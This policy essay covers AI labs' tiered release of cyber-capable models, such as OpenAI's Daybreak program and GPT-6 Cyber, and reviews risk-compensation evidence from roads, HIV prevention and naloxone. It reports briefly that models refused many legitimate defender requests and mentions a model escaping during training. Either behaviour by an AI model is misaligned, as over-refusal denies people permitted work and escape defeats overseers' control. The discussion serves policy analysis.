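The release on September 3 began with organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". A few days is too short for most organizations to find, test and install fixes. The lasting difference between defenders and the public is what each group can do with the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The version for ordinary Daybreak customers allows common defensive tasks, according to Fortune (2026). A small group of testers got the most powerful cyber abilities, and OpenAI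 planned to expand defensive access through Daybreak afterwards.

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue covers a broad range of defensive work, and Red covers more specialized jobs such as penetration testing, where a client hires experts to break into its own systems. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced in August that security companies including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could build these models into their services. OpenAI's reason was that attackers were moving faster than many security teams, while too many defenders still lacked access to the best models. The change also responded to a complaint from existing users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that AI models had been refusing many of defenders' legitimate requests.

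The conditions for access can include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logging, monitoring and human oversight. These conditions concern who uses the model and how. OpenAI also publishes some results that could serve as a measure of outside defenses. Its *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues found in 65 open-source projects, 661 patches written and 458 accepted by maintainers. But OpenAI presents these numbers as achievements and sets no level at which it would widen access.

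The next expansion followed a schedule. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized in finding and exploiting flaws, to selected Daybreak Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those, 588 were previously unknown. The company had sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed patches.

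A rule tied to defenses might have made OpenAI wait until those patches reached users. These customers have passed checks and their job is to find such flaws before criminals do, so delaying their access could delay the fixes. That is a good argument against making them wait, but it would not justify giving the same model to the public.

### The reasons for each expansion

| Date in 2026 | Wider access | Main stated reason |
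|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations | Defenders need to fix flaws before attackers get similar models |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview to about 150 more | Defenders need to adapt before rivals release similar models |
| June 9 | Fable 5 to the public | Better safeguards |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 to existing Glasswing partners | Continued defensive work with a cheaper, comparable or stronger model |
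| August 10 | OpenAI's cyber models to more security companies | Defenders lack access while attackers speed up |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak organizations, then paying users | Better safeguards |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber to selected vetted customers, then all approved ones | Defenders need to find and fix flaws before attackers do |

In these cases, no company argued that it could widen access because society had become better defended. The companies justified both public releases by citing better safeguards. The releases to defenders were meant to improve societal defenses, not to respond to improvements that had already happened. Weak outside security was a reason to give more defenders access to the model in Glasswing and Daybreak, whereas under a constant-risk rule it is a reason to withhold a model.

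The two positions are compatible, because a developer could give defenders early access now and release the same abilities to the public once the defenders have finished their work. Anthropic hoped for something like this, since it described Glasswing as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. But it never said how large that advantage would have to be before it removed Fable 5's cyber restrictions. When it did mention relaxing them, it made this conditional on more precise classifiers that would block fewer harmless requests.

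Neither company justified its public release by pointing to a rival's model, either. OpenAI's clause on rivals would have required it to say so publicly. For Astra, OpenAI instead argued that its safeguards had become stronger.

Commercial need is harder to rule out. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview and wrote that it wanted to reach as many users as possible, as quickly and safely as it could. OpenAI's security partners sell products that use its models, although OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Neither company cited revenue as a reason to accept more risk, but this is weak evidence about their motives, since a company has little to gain from announcing such a reason.

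### Which outside conditions can change the rules?

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release. The group considers the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm, the safeguards in place and "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. Societal defenses are not listed separately. An assessor could count them when estimating how likely a harm is, but the framework does not require it.

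Defenses have a more definite role at an earlier stage, when OpenAI decides which dangers its framework should cover. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be either immediate or inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate". OpenAI drew these criteria partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework. If governments became able to produce and distribute a vaccine against any new virus within weeks, OpenAI could argue that a slow-moving outbreak no longer met this criterion. That would be a much blunter change than raising a threshold by one step, because the thresholds don't apply to a danger that fails the criteria.

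OpenAI did something close to this in 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the categories with binding thresholds and into a list for further research. Its reasons included the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialized equipment, and the legal controls on equipment and information. These barriers are outside the model, and controls on nuclear material are a clear example of a societal defense. But they had existed for decades, and OpenAI didn't claim that nuclear security had recently improved. It was responding to how strong the barriers already were, and to its inability to fully study a classified subject.

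OpenAI explains its High threshold for cybersecurity by saying that a model could upset "the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". A change in that balance would be a natural reason to revisit the threshold, but the framework has no procedure for this. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It was still working on that update on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical.

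The clearest example of a restriction tied to outside defenses concerns training. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access, citing the state of alignment research, its monitoring systems and "the security of internet infrastructure". If websites and networks became much harder to break into, one of these three reasons would weaken. A model that escapes during training can do less damage on a well-defended internet, and so can a criminal using a released model.

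OpenAI has also proposed "dynamic" industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, according to the RBC-Ukraine news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would review the limits regularly as safety, cyber defense and human abilities develop. This is the nearest that either company has come to a threshold that moves with defenses. However, the limits are meant to keep very capable systems understandable and under human control, which is a separate problem from misuse by criminals. Cyber defense is only one of several factors in the review, and a commitment to regular review doesn't settle how much it would have to improve before a limit moved. The proposal would also require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, beginning with proof that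 they can monitor the system's behavior.

The escape clause in Anthropic's earlier policies also concerned rivals. Google DeepMind predicts that thresholds will change as infrastructure adapts, but this is too general to work as a rule. In companies' written rules, a rival's behavior is a more explicit reason for change than an improvement in society's defenses.

### The same head start in biology

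Anthropic's plans for biology again make wider access depend on safeguards. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use Fable 5 without those restrictions, to speed up medical research and the search for new therapies, and to expand the program while improving the safeguards. Some of that research might produce vaccines or drugs against a pandemic, but Anthropic did not describe the program as a head start for biodefense in the way that Glasswing was for cybersecurity.

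SecureBio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes, thinks governments should prepare now for a model whose biological abilities cause the same alarm as Mythos Preview's hacking. It calls Glasswing "an ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. The next company may not do the same, and the hasty withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests how governments would respond without preparation.

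Testers also get less warning in biology than in cybersecurity. A model can find a software flaw, write the exploit and carry out the attack entirely on computers, so testers can observe most of the process. To cause biological harm, a person still has to obtain materials, use equipment and get experiments to work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to grow gradually as models help more with each step, with no obvious moment when a model becomes dangerous.

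It recommends that the US government require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and offer some protection from lawsuits to developers who submit to tests and fix the problems found. Technical bodies would standardize the tests so that results are comparable between models and over time. By default, developers would withhold advanced biological abilities from users whose identity and purpose have not been verified.

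Better tests would help only if they track real danger. SecureBio's index combines several measures, such as how well a model solves laboratory problems or writes code for laboratory machines. One reader asked how a higher score would show that a non-expert is more dangerous in an actual laboratory, and the index alone isn't enough to establish that.

These proposals would help officials decide who should have access to a model, but they would not by themselves supply the vaccines, protective equipment or disease surveillance that make an attack less deadly. Those defenses take much longer to deploy than software patches. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Users may be slow to install the fix, but it costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine has to go through human trials, and then factories have to make every dose and clinics have to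 administer it. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, which was exceptionally fast, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. Stockpiling masks and persuading every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders are also slow, though both can begin before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. If a biological version of Glasswing lasted only the nine weeks that separated Mythos Preview from Fable 5, it would end before a new vaccine had completed its first trial.

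## How much of a safety gain do drivers give back?

A constant-risk rule is designed to give back the whole safety gain from better defenses. Some economists think drivers do much the same without a rule, by going faster or paying less attention as their cars become safer. Roads are a good place to test this because governments count traffic deaths carefully and researchers know when each safety law took effect.

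Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses a simple formula to compare the results:

actual safety gain = (1 + *f*) × expected safety gain

The expected gain is what engineers predict if everyone keeps driving as before, and *f* measures how drivers' response changes that gain. If better brakes are expected to prevent 20% of crashes but prevent only 15%, *f* is −0.25 and the offset is 25%. An *f* of −1 means that drivers gave back the whole gain. *f* can also be positive, for example if fastening a seat belt reminds people that they might crash and makes them more careful.

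### Peltzman's projection

The US government began requiring several car safety features in the mid to late 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they included seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this estimate in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975).

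Vrolix (2006) describes Peltzman's method in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the research. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 until the rules began, linking the death rate to alcohol, youth, speed, the cost of an accident, income and a trend over time. He then projected the rate forward to 1972 without the new rules and compared the projection with the actual rate.

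If the engineers were right, about 100 people would have died for every 120 in the projection. But Peltzman found no sign that the rules had lowered the death rate, and concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete". He reached the same conclusion about total deaths by comparing states.

The figures over time also suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, while pedestrian deaths and nonfatal crashes rose. The comparison between states did not show this shift. Peltzman thought rational drivers would produce it. In his account, drivers trade safety for "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. A padded dashboard makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver, who therefore drives faster, but it does not protect pedestrians. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* works through a version of this model in which drivers give back the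 whole gain. With other preferences they would give back less, so theory alone cannot determine the size of the offset.

Peltzman was more confident about the rules' effect on deaths than about their effect on driving. In a sentence that opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he said the finding he could put forward "most confidently" was that the rules had not affected the death rate. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph published in December 1975, he described the evidence as only "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". He had not observed anyone driving. He inferred riskier driving from deaths that his model did not otherwise explain, so an error in the model's projection would look just like a change in behavior.

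### The reanalyses

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that the projection did contain such errors. Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates even in the years before regulation. Robertson also objected to several of Peltzman's proxies for things he could not observe, and to the way he combined different kinds of road user. If more people take up motorcycling, for instance, more people die outside cars even when car drivers behave as before. After Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed the proxies he considered misleading, the same kind of model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

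A better test is to compare regulated cars with unregulated ones, since only drivers of the regulated cars have extra protection to give back. Robertson (1981) did this in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

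Economists sympathetic to Peltzman's approach also found smaller offsets. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but it was far too small to cancel the lives saved inside cars. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

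These results are strong evidence that drivers did not give back all of the safety gain from the 1960s rules. They may still have given back some of it, and economists call a partial offset a Peltzman effect too.

### Seat belt laws and other road users

Seat belts cut a driver's or front-seat passenger's chance of dying in a crash by 40% to 50%, according to research that Vrolix summarizes. Seat belt laws are useful for studying compensation because they can get most drivers to start wearing belts within months. If belted drivers become reckless, the clearest sign should be more deaths among people outside the car, who gain nothing from the belt.

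Andrew Harvey and James Durbin (1986) looked for this in Britain, which made belts compulsory in January 1983. They modeled monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984, allowing for traffic, petrol prices and the season. William Evans and John Graham (1991) did a similar analysis of deaths in all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987. Their estimates for people outside cars come from states with weaker enforcement, where police could penalize an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offense.

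| Estimated effect of belt laws | People in cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin, Britain | −23% (drivers) | +7.8% | +13.4% | |
| William Evans and Graham, United States | −8% | +8.7% | +14.3% | +3.4% |

The percentage increases look almost as large as the savings, or larger, but far more people die inside cars than outside them. According to LibreTexts, 36,650 people died on US roads in 2018. Almost 5,000 were motorcyclists and 7,354 were not in or on a motor vehicle, which leaves about 24,300 in cars and trucks. With that mix, the American percentages would mean about 1,900 lives saved and just over 800 lost, so the extra deaths would offset a little over 40% of the savings. This calculation is rough because it applies estimates from the 1980s to 2018 and the percentages do not all come from the same states. But even if belted drivers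 caused all the extra deaths, the laws would have saved lives overall.

It is doubtful that the seat belt laws caused these increases. Harvey and Durbin warned that other factors might explain the British ones. The geographer John Adams, who has long argued that compensation is important, compared pedestrians and cyclists hit by vehicles the law covered with those hit by exempt vehicles. He found a change for the worse among those hit by covered vehicles. Later researchers found that adjusting for how much each type of vehicle was on the road removed part of this change. Another reanalysis estimated that injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 7% to 13%.

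Later American studies found less sign of harm to others. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used data on belt use in each state and accounted for the possibility that a high death rate prompts people to buckle up. They found that belt laws clearly reduced total deaths, and found no significant effect of belt use on how people drove. David Houston and Lilliard Richardson (2007), using data from 1985 to 2002, found that states had fewer pedestrian deaths when more people wore belts.

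Cohen and Einav's estimate of lives saved was still smaller than the official one. Compensation could explain the gap, but so could what Leonard Evans calls selective recruitment, in which the first people to obey a belt law tend to be careful already. Suppose a fifth of drivers account for half of all deaths and never buckle up, while everyone else starts buckling up because of a new law. If belts halve the risk of death, an engineer who treats all drivers alike will expect deaths to fall by 40%. They fall by only 25%, because the drivers who changed their habits account for only half of deaths. The shortfall looks like an offset of 37.5%, although nobody has changed how they drive.

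### Watching belted drivers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching people drive. When the Canadian province of Newfoundland began to enforce a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Adrian Lund and Paul Zador (1984) took measurements at roadside sites before and after enforcement began. They recorded drivers' speed, their distance from the car ahead, whether they stopped at amber lights, and the gaps they accepted when turning left across traffic. They took the same measurements in Nova Scotia, where there was no such law and belt use hardly changed.

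Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. Because 61% of drivers had started wearing seat belts, even a moderate increase in recklessness should have been visible.

Two experiments, however, suggest that wearing a belt can make some people drive less cautiously. Frederick Streff and Scott Geller (1988) had people drive go-karts around a track with and without a belt. Those who began unbelted and then put one on sped up. Wiel Janssen (1994) put Dutch drivers in an instrumented car on a 105 km freeway route. Drivers who normally refused to wear belts went faster when he made them wear one. According to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article from the go-kart team, these drivers also followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at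 higher speeds and braked later. In a follow-up, Janssen found that new wearers were still adjusting their driving.

The two results are compatible if compensation is real but small, or if it occurs mainly in drivers who resist belts. An experimenter's request to buckle up also draws attention to the belt in a way that daily habit does not. Geller concluded from his and his colleagues' experience that people compensate, but he does not think this cancels the benefit of protection. Evans, who wrote before Janssen's study, judged that *f* for belts lies between −0.1 and 0.2, which means that drivers give back at most about a tenth of the gain and may even add to it by driving more carefully.

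### Brakes that drivers can feel

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops in a shorter distance. They performed excellently on test tracks, and a German researcher predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had them.

A Munich taxi company had otherwise identical taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, and assigned them to drivers at random. Over several years the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked very hard more often.

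The Munich drivers gave back the whole safety gain as measured by the number of crashes. But the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected.

Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly. Those with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without them. At 60 km/h, that is 10 meters closer.

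Crash records for ordinary cars are harder to interpret. In five American states, anti-lock brakes made a car 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead on a wet road, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because the car behind had older brakes and could not stop as quickly. That cancels much of the benefit without anyone taking more risk. In Australia, cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but were about 36% more likely to run off the road, with no net change in crashes. Riskier driving is only one possible cause of that pattern.

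Experiments with other features that drivers can feel also show substantial offsets. Evans and Robert Herman (1976) changed a car's acceleration and asked drivers when they would still cross in front of an oncoming vehicle. The stronger acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety. They gave back 0.37 seconds of it, or 74%, by accepting tighter gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tires took a curve faster than other drivers, though they still had a larger margin before skidding.

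These drivers gave back more than belted drivers seem to, probably because they notice better brakes or acceleration whenever they use the pedals. A belt makes a difference only in a serious crash, which most people rarely experience. O'Neill and Williams draw the same distinction in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*. They accept that better brakes or headlights may lead people to drive faster, but see no reason why an airbag should. Drivers who use better brakes to go faster also arrive sooner, so they gain something from the added risk.

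The evidence on airbags, however, is disputed. An American team found that personal injury claims rose for many car models after airbags became standard, and concluded that drivers of those cars had become more aggressive. O'Neill and Williams object that many studies found substantial reductions in driver deaths. Both findings could be true if drivers had more minor crashes and fewer fatal ones, but the claims data do not show how people drove.

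Occasionally a safety measure seems to make people less safe. A five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings recorded 177 people hit at the painted crossings and 31 at the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure while drivers took no extra care. Because the paint gave little real protection, even a small increase in pedestrians' risk-taking outweighed it.

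### When speed pays

A racing driver who takes more risk can gain a place, prize money and sponsors, while an ordinary driver usually gains only a minute or two. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where cars have become much safer and every race has detailed records of crashes and injuries. They found strong evidence that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) also found a Peltzman effect in NASCAR after it required drivers to wear head and neck restraints.

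Researchers have a better chance of detecting an offset in racing than on public roads. They can see how much protection each car has, the drivers are skilled enough to use it, and the reward for doing so is large. Even if crashes increase, deaths may not, because the new equipment makes each crash less dangerous. If crashes rise by 50% and the chance of injury in each one falls by half, injuries fall by a quarter.

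Racing drivers are also a poor guide to how ordinary motorists treat risk. Evans reports that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at about 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary American drivers. He doubts that one theory of risk could cover both groups, because most people on most trips are not trying to save every second. The size of an offset may therefore depend as much on the reward for taking a risk as on the protection.

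### Risk homeostasis

In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made the much stronger claim that the accident rate eventually returns to its old level after a safety improvement. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk and constantly compares it with the risk they perceive. They speed up or pay less attention when a road seems safer than their target, and take more care when it seems more dangerous. A lasting change in the accident rate therefore requires changing the target, for example by rewarding people for driving without accidents.

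Many studies that support risk compensation therefore do not support risk homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023), a COVID-19 article, describes homeostasis as a proposed mental mechanism behind compensation, but people might also compensate for other reasons.

Wilde's favorite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Traffic deaths fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years. In Wilde, Robertson and Pless's debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, the argument for homeostasis is that drivers were cautious until they learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. This explanation is plausible, but it shows only that frightened people drive carefully. Almost any theory would predict a return to the old death rate, because the roads were about as dangerous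 as before once everyone was used to driving on the right.

A better test is a change that makes roads permanently safer. Evans argues that if drivers had a fixed target, *f* should be −1 almost everywhere, but measured values range from below −1 to above zero. Risk also varies too much between places and periods to fit a fixed target. Deaths per mile on some rural American roads were more than nine times those on urban interstates, and the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times the rate in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, not per mile, but Evans calculates that converting the figures could not remove differences this large.

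Wilde preferred to count deaths per person, which showed no clear trend in the United States between 1927 and 1987, even though deaths per kilometer fell to about a ninth of their earlier level. O'Neill and Williams, who worked for a research institute funded by American car insurers, replied that no plausible mechanism could hold the national rate steady, because drivers would need to know the rate and adjust to it together. The rate also fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% over the following decade.

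Wilde's critics do have to account for the fact in his figures that people drive more when driving becomes safer and cheaper, and the extra miles offset some of the safety gained per mile. But people also drive more for other reasons, such as higher incomes and longer commutes, so we can't assume the extra travel was a response to safety. The extra travel also has benefits of its own, as better AI models would.

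Most researchers have rejected the theory. In a 2000 review lecture, Hedlund said that its extreme versions had attracted little support, and Evans compared the debate to one over whether the earth is flat. The idea has had more influence on street design. Adams (2007), in *Risk compensation deniers*, noted that research behind British planning guidance listed risk homeostasis among the most important things to consider. "Shared space" designs remove curbs and road markings so that drivers feel less certain and slow down. These designs can work if drivers respond to danger at all, even if they don't restore risk to a fixed level.

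### A plausible range

Together, the road studies suggest that drivers give back part of the safety gain in some settings, usually less than half. For seat belts, the offset may be close to zero. Vrolix also finds that changes in behavior tend to shrink the benefits of safety programs without eliminating them. The larger offsets come from brakes, acceleration and racing, where people can feel the improvement and benefit from using it. Some of those offsets exceed half, especially when researchers measure driving style or count crashes without allowing for their severity.

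US traffic deaths per head fell by more than half between the start of federal regulation in the 1960s and 2012. Better emergency care and stricter drunk-driving laws probably account for part of the decline, but the decline is still hard to reconcile with claims that drivers give back the entire safety gain.

Recent studies have not narrowed the range much. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (2023) used national police records in Israel and found that safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets only among drivers already prone to violations. The average response can therefore be near zero even when a small group responds strongly. The article also describes mixed results for cyclists. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with little evidence of harmful side effects, but in one experiment men, though not women, rode faster with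 a helmet on.

Part of the difficulty is that people adjust slowly. Janssen's new belt wearers were still changing their behavior at the follow-up, and Swedish drivers' caution took up to two years to wear off. New equipment also spreads slowly, because people keep cars for many years. When Peltzman's data ended in 1972, many Americans were still driving cars built before the rules.

Suppose a law immediately reduces deaths by 10%, and drivers give back 4 percentage points of that over the next three years, an offset of 40%. A six-month study will miss almost all of the offset, while a three-year study has to separate it from everything else that affects deaths, such as fuel prices, new roads and policing. If the researcher misjudges the underlying trend by just 1 point a year, the error after three years is 3 points, which could hide most of the offset or nearly double it. British researchers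 had this problem with the 1983 seat belt law because new breath tests for drunk drivers arrived at about the same time. Adams argued that nobody could confidently credit the fall in deaths to belts.

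## Do people take more risks when protected against infection or computer attack?

The defenses that matter most for AI release are vaccines, drugs and computer security. Medical researchers can give the protection to a random half of their volunteers and make the rest wait, which road researchers can rarely do. If the two groups then behave differently, the protection probably caused the difference.

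### Drugs that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, usually as one pill a day. It does not protect against gonorrhea, chlamydia or syphilis. If PrEP users give up condoms, those infections should rise even while HIV falls.

Testing whether people take more risks on PrEP, medication that prevents HIV, requires participants who know what they are taking. Most early trials could not test this because they gave some participants a placebo and told nobody who had the real drug. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes a review of 18 studies that found no link between PrEP and riskier sex, but most of those studies were randomized trials of this kind.

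McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) reported a trial of PrEP in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*. They recruited 544 men at 13 English clinics who had recently had anal sex with men without a condom. About half got PrEP at once, and the others were due to get it a year later.

| Outcome | PrEP at once | PrEP deferred |
|---|---|---|
| New HIV infections per 100 person-years | 1.2 | 9.0 |
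| Receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners | 21% | 12% |
| At least one other bacterial sexually transmitted infection | 57% | 50% |

HIV infections were 86% lower among the men who got PrEP immediately than among those who got it later, although some of the men who got it immediately seem to have taken more risks. Giving PrEP to thirteen such men for a year would prevent one infection. Men who came in to collect pills also got tested more often, and the difference in other sexually transmitted infections mostly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate increase, and after a year only 406 of the men answered the questions about sex.

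The reduction in HIV was larger than in any previous placebo trial. McCormack and colleagues suggest this is partly because people take a pill more reliably when they know it is real. Knowing about the protection can therefore make it work better, which the theory of risk compensation leaves out.

*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies whose participants knew they were on PrEP. Nearly all the participants were men who have sex with men.

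- **Condom use.** Thirteen studies with 5,008 people measured changes in sexual behavior. None found a significant rise in the share of men who had any sex without a condom, but most found some sign that condom use had declined. In two studies, between 25% and 41% of participants said they used condoms less.
- **Other infections.** Eight studies with 4,388 people measured these. The odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher on PrEP. The odds of any sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher, with a margin of error that just included no change. In studies that finished in 2016 or later, the increase was 47%.

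Most of these studies compared people with themselves before they started PrEP, so infections that were spreading anyway could explain part of the rise. The typical study also lasted only six months.

*Efficacy and Safety of Oral TDF-Based Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, a review of 14 studies, estimates that PrEP reduces new HIV infections by about 76% among men who have sex with men. The net effect on HIV is therefore clearly positive, though the additional cases of chlamydia are a harm.

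Arithmetic shows why the HIV benefit can persist even when people take more risks. Suppose a drug cuts the risk from each exposure by 86%. A man who doubles his exposures still has 28% of his original risk, so he loses about 16% of the drug's benefit. To lose all of it, he would need about seven times as many exposures as before.

*Sexual behaviour and incidence of sexually transmitted infections* (van den Elshout, Wijstma and colleagues, 2024) has the longest follow-up, tracking 367 PrEP users in Amsterdam for a median of 3.9 years. Two of them caught HIV. Other sexually transmitted infections were common, at 87 diagnoses per 100 person-years, but did not increase over time. Sex without a condom with casual partners fell by about 8% a year.

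That decline doesn't rule out compensation, because the researchers left the first visit out of the trend. At that visit, the median participant reported six such encounters in the previous three months, compared with a median of ten over the whole study. Users may have become less careful when they started PrEP and then slowly more careful again.

The pattern was different among African women. *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* reports that 89% had not used a condom the last time they had sex before the study began, and 88% a year later, with no difference between those who started PrEP and those who declined it. So few of these women used condoms at the start that use had little room to fall. Those who started PrEP reported new partners more often, but they may have wanted PrEP because they had new partners.

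### Circumcision and vaccination

Circumcision gives men weaker protection. In three African trials with about 11,000 participants, it cut a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by more than half, according to *Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men*. If the reduction were exactly half, a man who doubled his exposures after circumcision would face about the same risk as before.

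The evidence suggests that few men take more risks after being circumcised. In *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya*, Mattson, Campbell and colleagues (2008) took detailed sexual histories from men in one of the trials at the start, after six months and after a year. They scored each man on 18 kinds of risky behavior and found no risk compensation among the circumcised men. The men knew whether they had been circumcised, so the placebo problem doesn't arise. However, they took part before the trials had shown that circumcision worked, and might have behaved differently if they had been sure that it did.

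*Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* summarizes the later research. A review by Gao and colleagues found that circumcised men took no more risks, and a pooled analysis by Kwamba and colleagues found no risk compensation for at least two years after the operation. Some other studies found possible signs of it, including one in which men had more partners but also used more condoms.

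*A comparison of sexual risk behaviours and HIV seroprevalence* used Ugandan national surveys from 2004 and 2011, before and after the government began promoting circumcision. Circumcised men's use of condoms with partners outside marriage fell between the surveys, with no similar fall among uncircumcised men. That could be risk compensation, although other risky behaviors did not change significantly. Circumcised men were less likely to have HIV in both surveys, despite reporting more risky behavior overall.

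COVID-19 vaccines raised the same worry, since vaccinated people might stop wearing masks or keeping their distance. *COVID-19 vaccination and changes in preventive behaviours* examines these precautions in Switzerland during the main vaccine roll-out in 2021. Both became less common, but vaccinated people reported them more often than unvaccinated people throughout. There was no clear difference in how quickly the two groups gave them up.

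This is evidence against the idea that vaccination makes recipients careless. But the Swiss authorities were lifting restrictions at the time, and more of the population was becoming immune. Everyone may have relaxed because the country seemed safer, and comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people can't reveal a response that both groups share. Such a response would matter more for AI policy, because societal defenses such as disease surveillance protect whole populations at once. The Swiss results also cover only precautions, so they do not show the net effect on infections.

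### The dispute over naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if somebody gives it in time. American states have passed laws that make it easier for drug users, their families and their friends to get it. The drug saves people who would otherwise die, but economists disagree about whether the laws have reduced total deaths.

Because states passed naloxone access laws at different times, Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, could compare what happened in a state after its law with what happened over the same period in states without one. After the laws, more people went to emergency rooms because of opioids and opioid-related theft rose, with no measurable net fall in deaths. Doleac told CNN (2018) that each use of opioids had become less likely to kill, but that people used them often enough to leave the number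 of deaths unchanged. That would be an offset of 100%. An earlier version of the paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported that deaths in the Midwest rose by 14%, which would mean the laws did net harm there.

Doleac and Mukherjee describe two ways in which access to naloxone could increase drug use. People might use opioids more dangerously because an overdose is less likely to kill them, or people whom naloxone saves might keep using drugs. Only the first is risk compensation, but more emergency visits and thefts are consistent with both. For example, someone whose friend revives them may go to the hospital instead of dying at home, which adds an emergency visit even though the law has worked.

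Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) had a more favorable result in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, a working paper that used death records from 1999 to 2014. They found that the laws were associated with 9% to 10% fewer opioid deaths. They also found no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers, which they would have expected if the laws had encouraged drug use generally. But the fall in deaths came mainly from states that had passed their laws before 2011.

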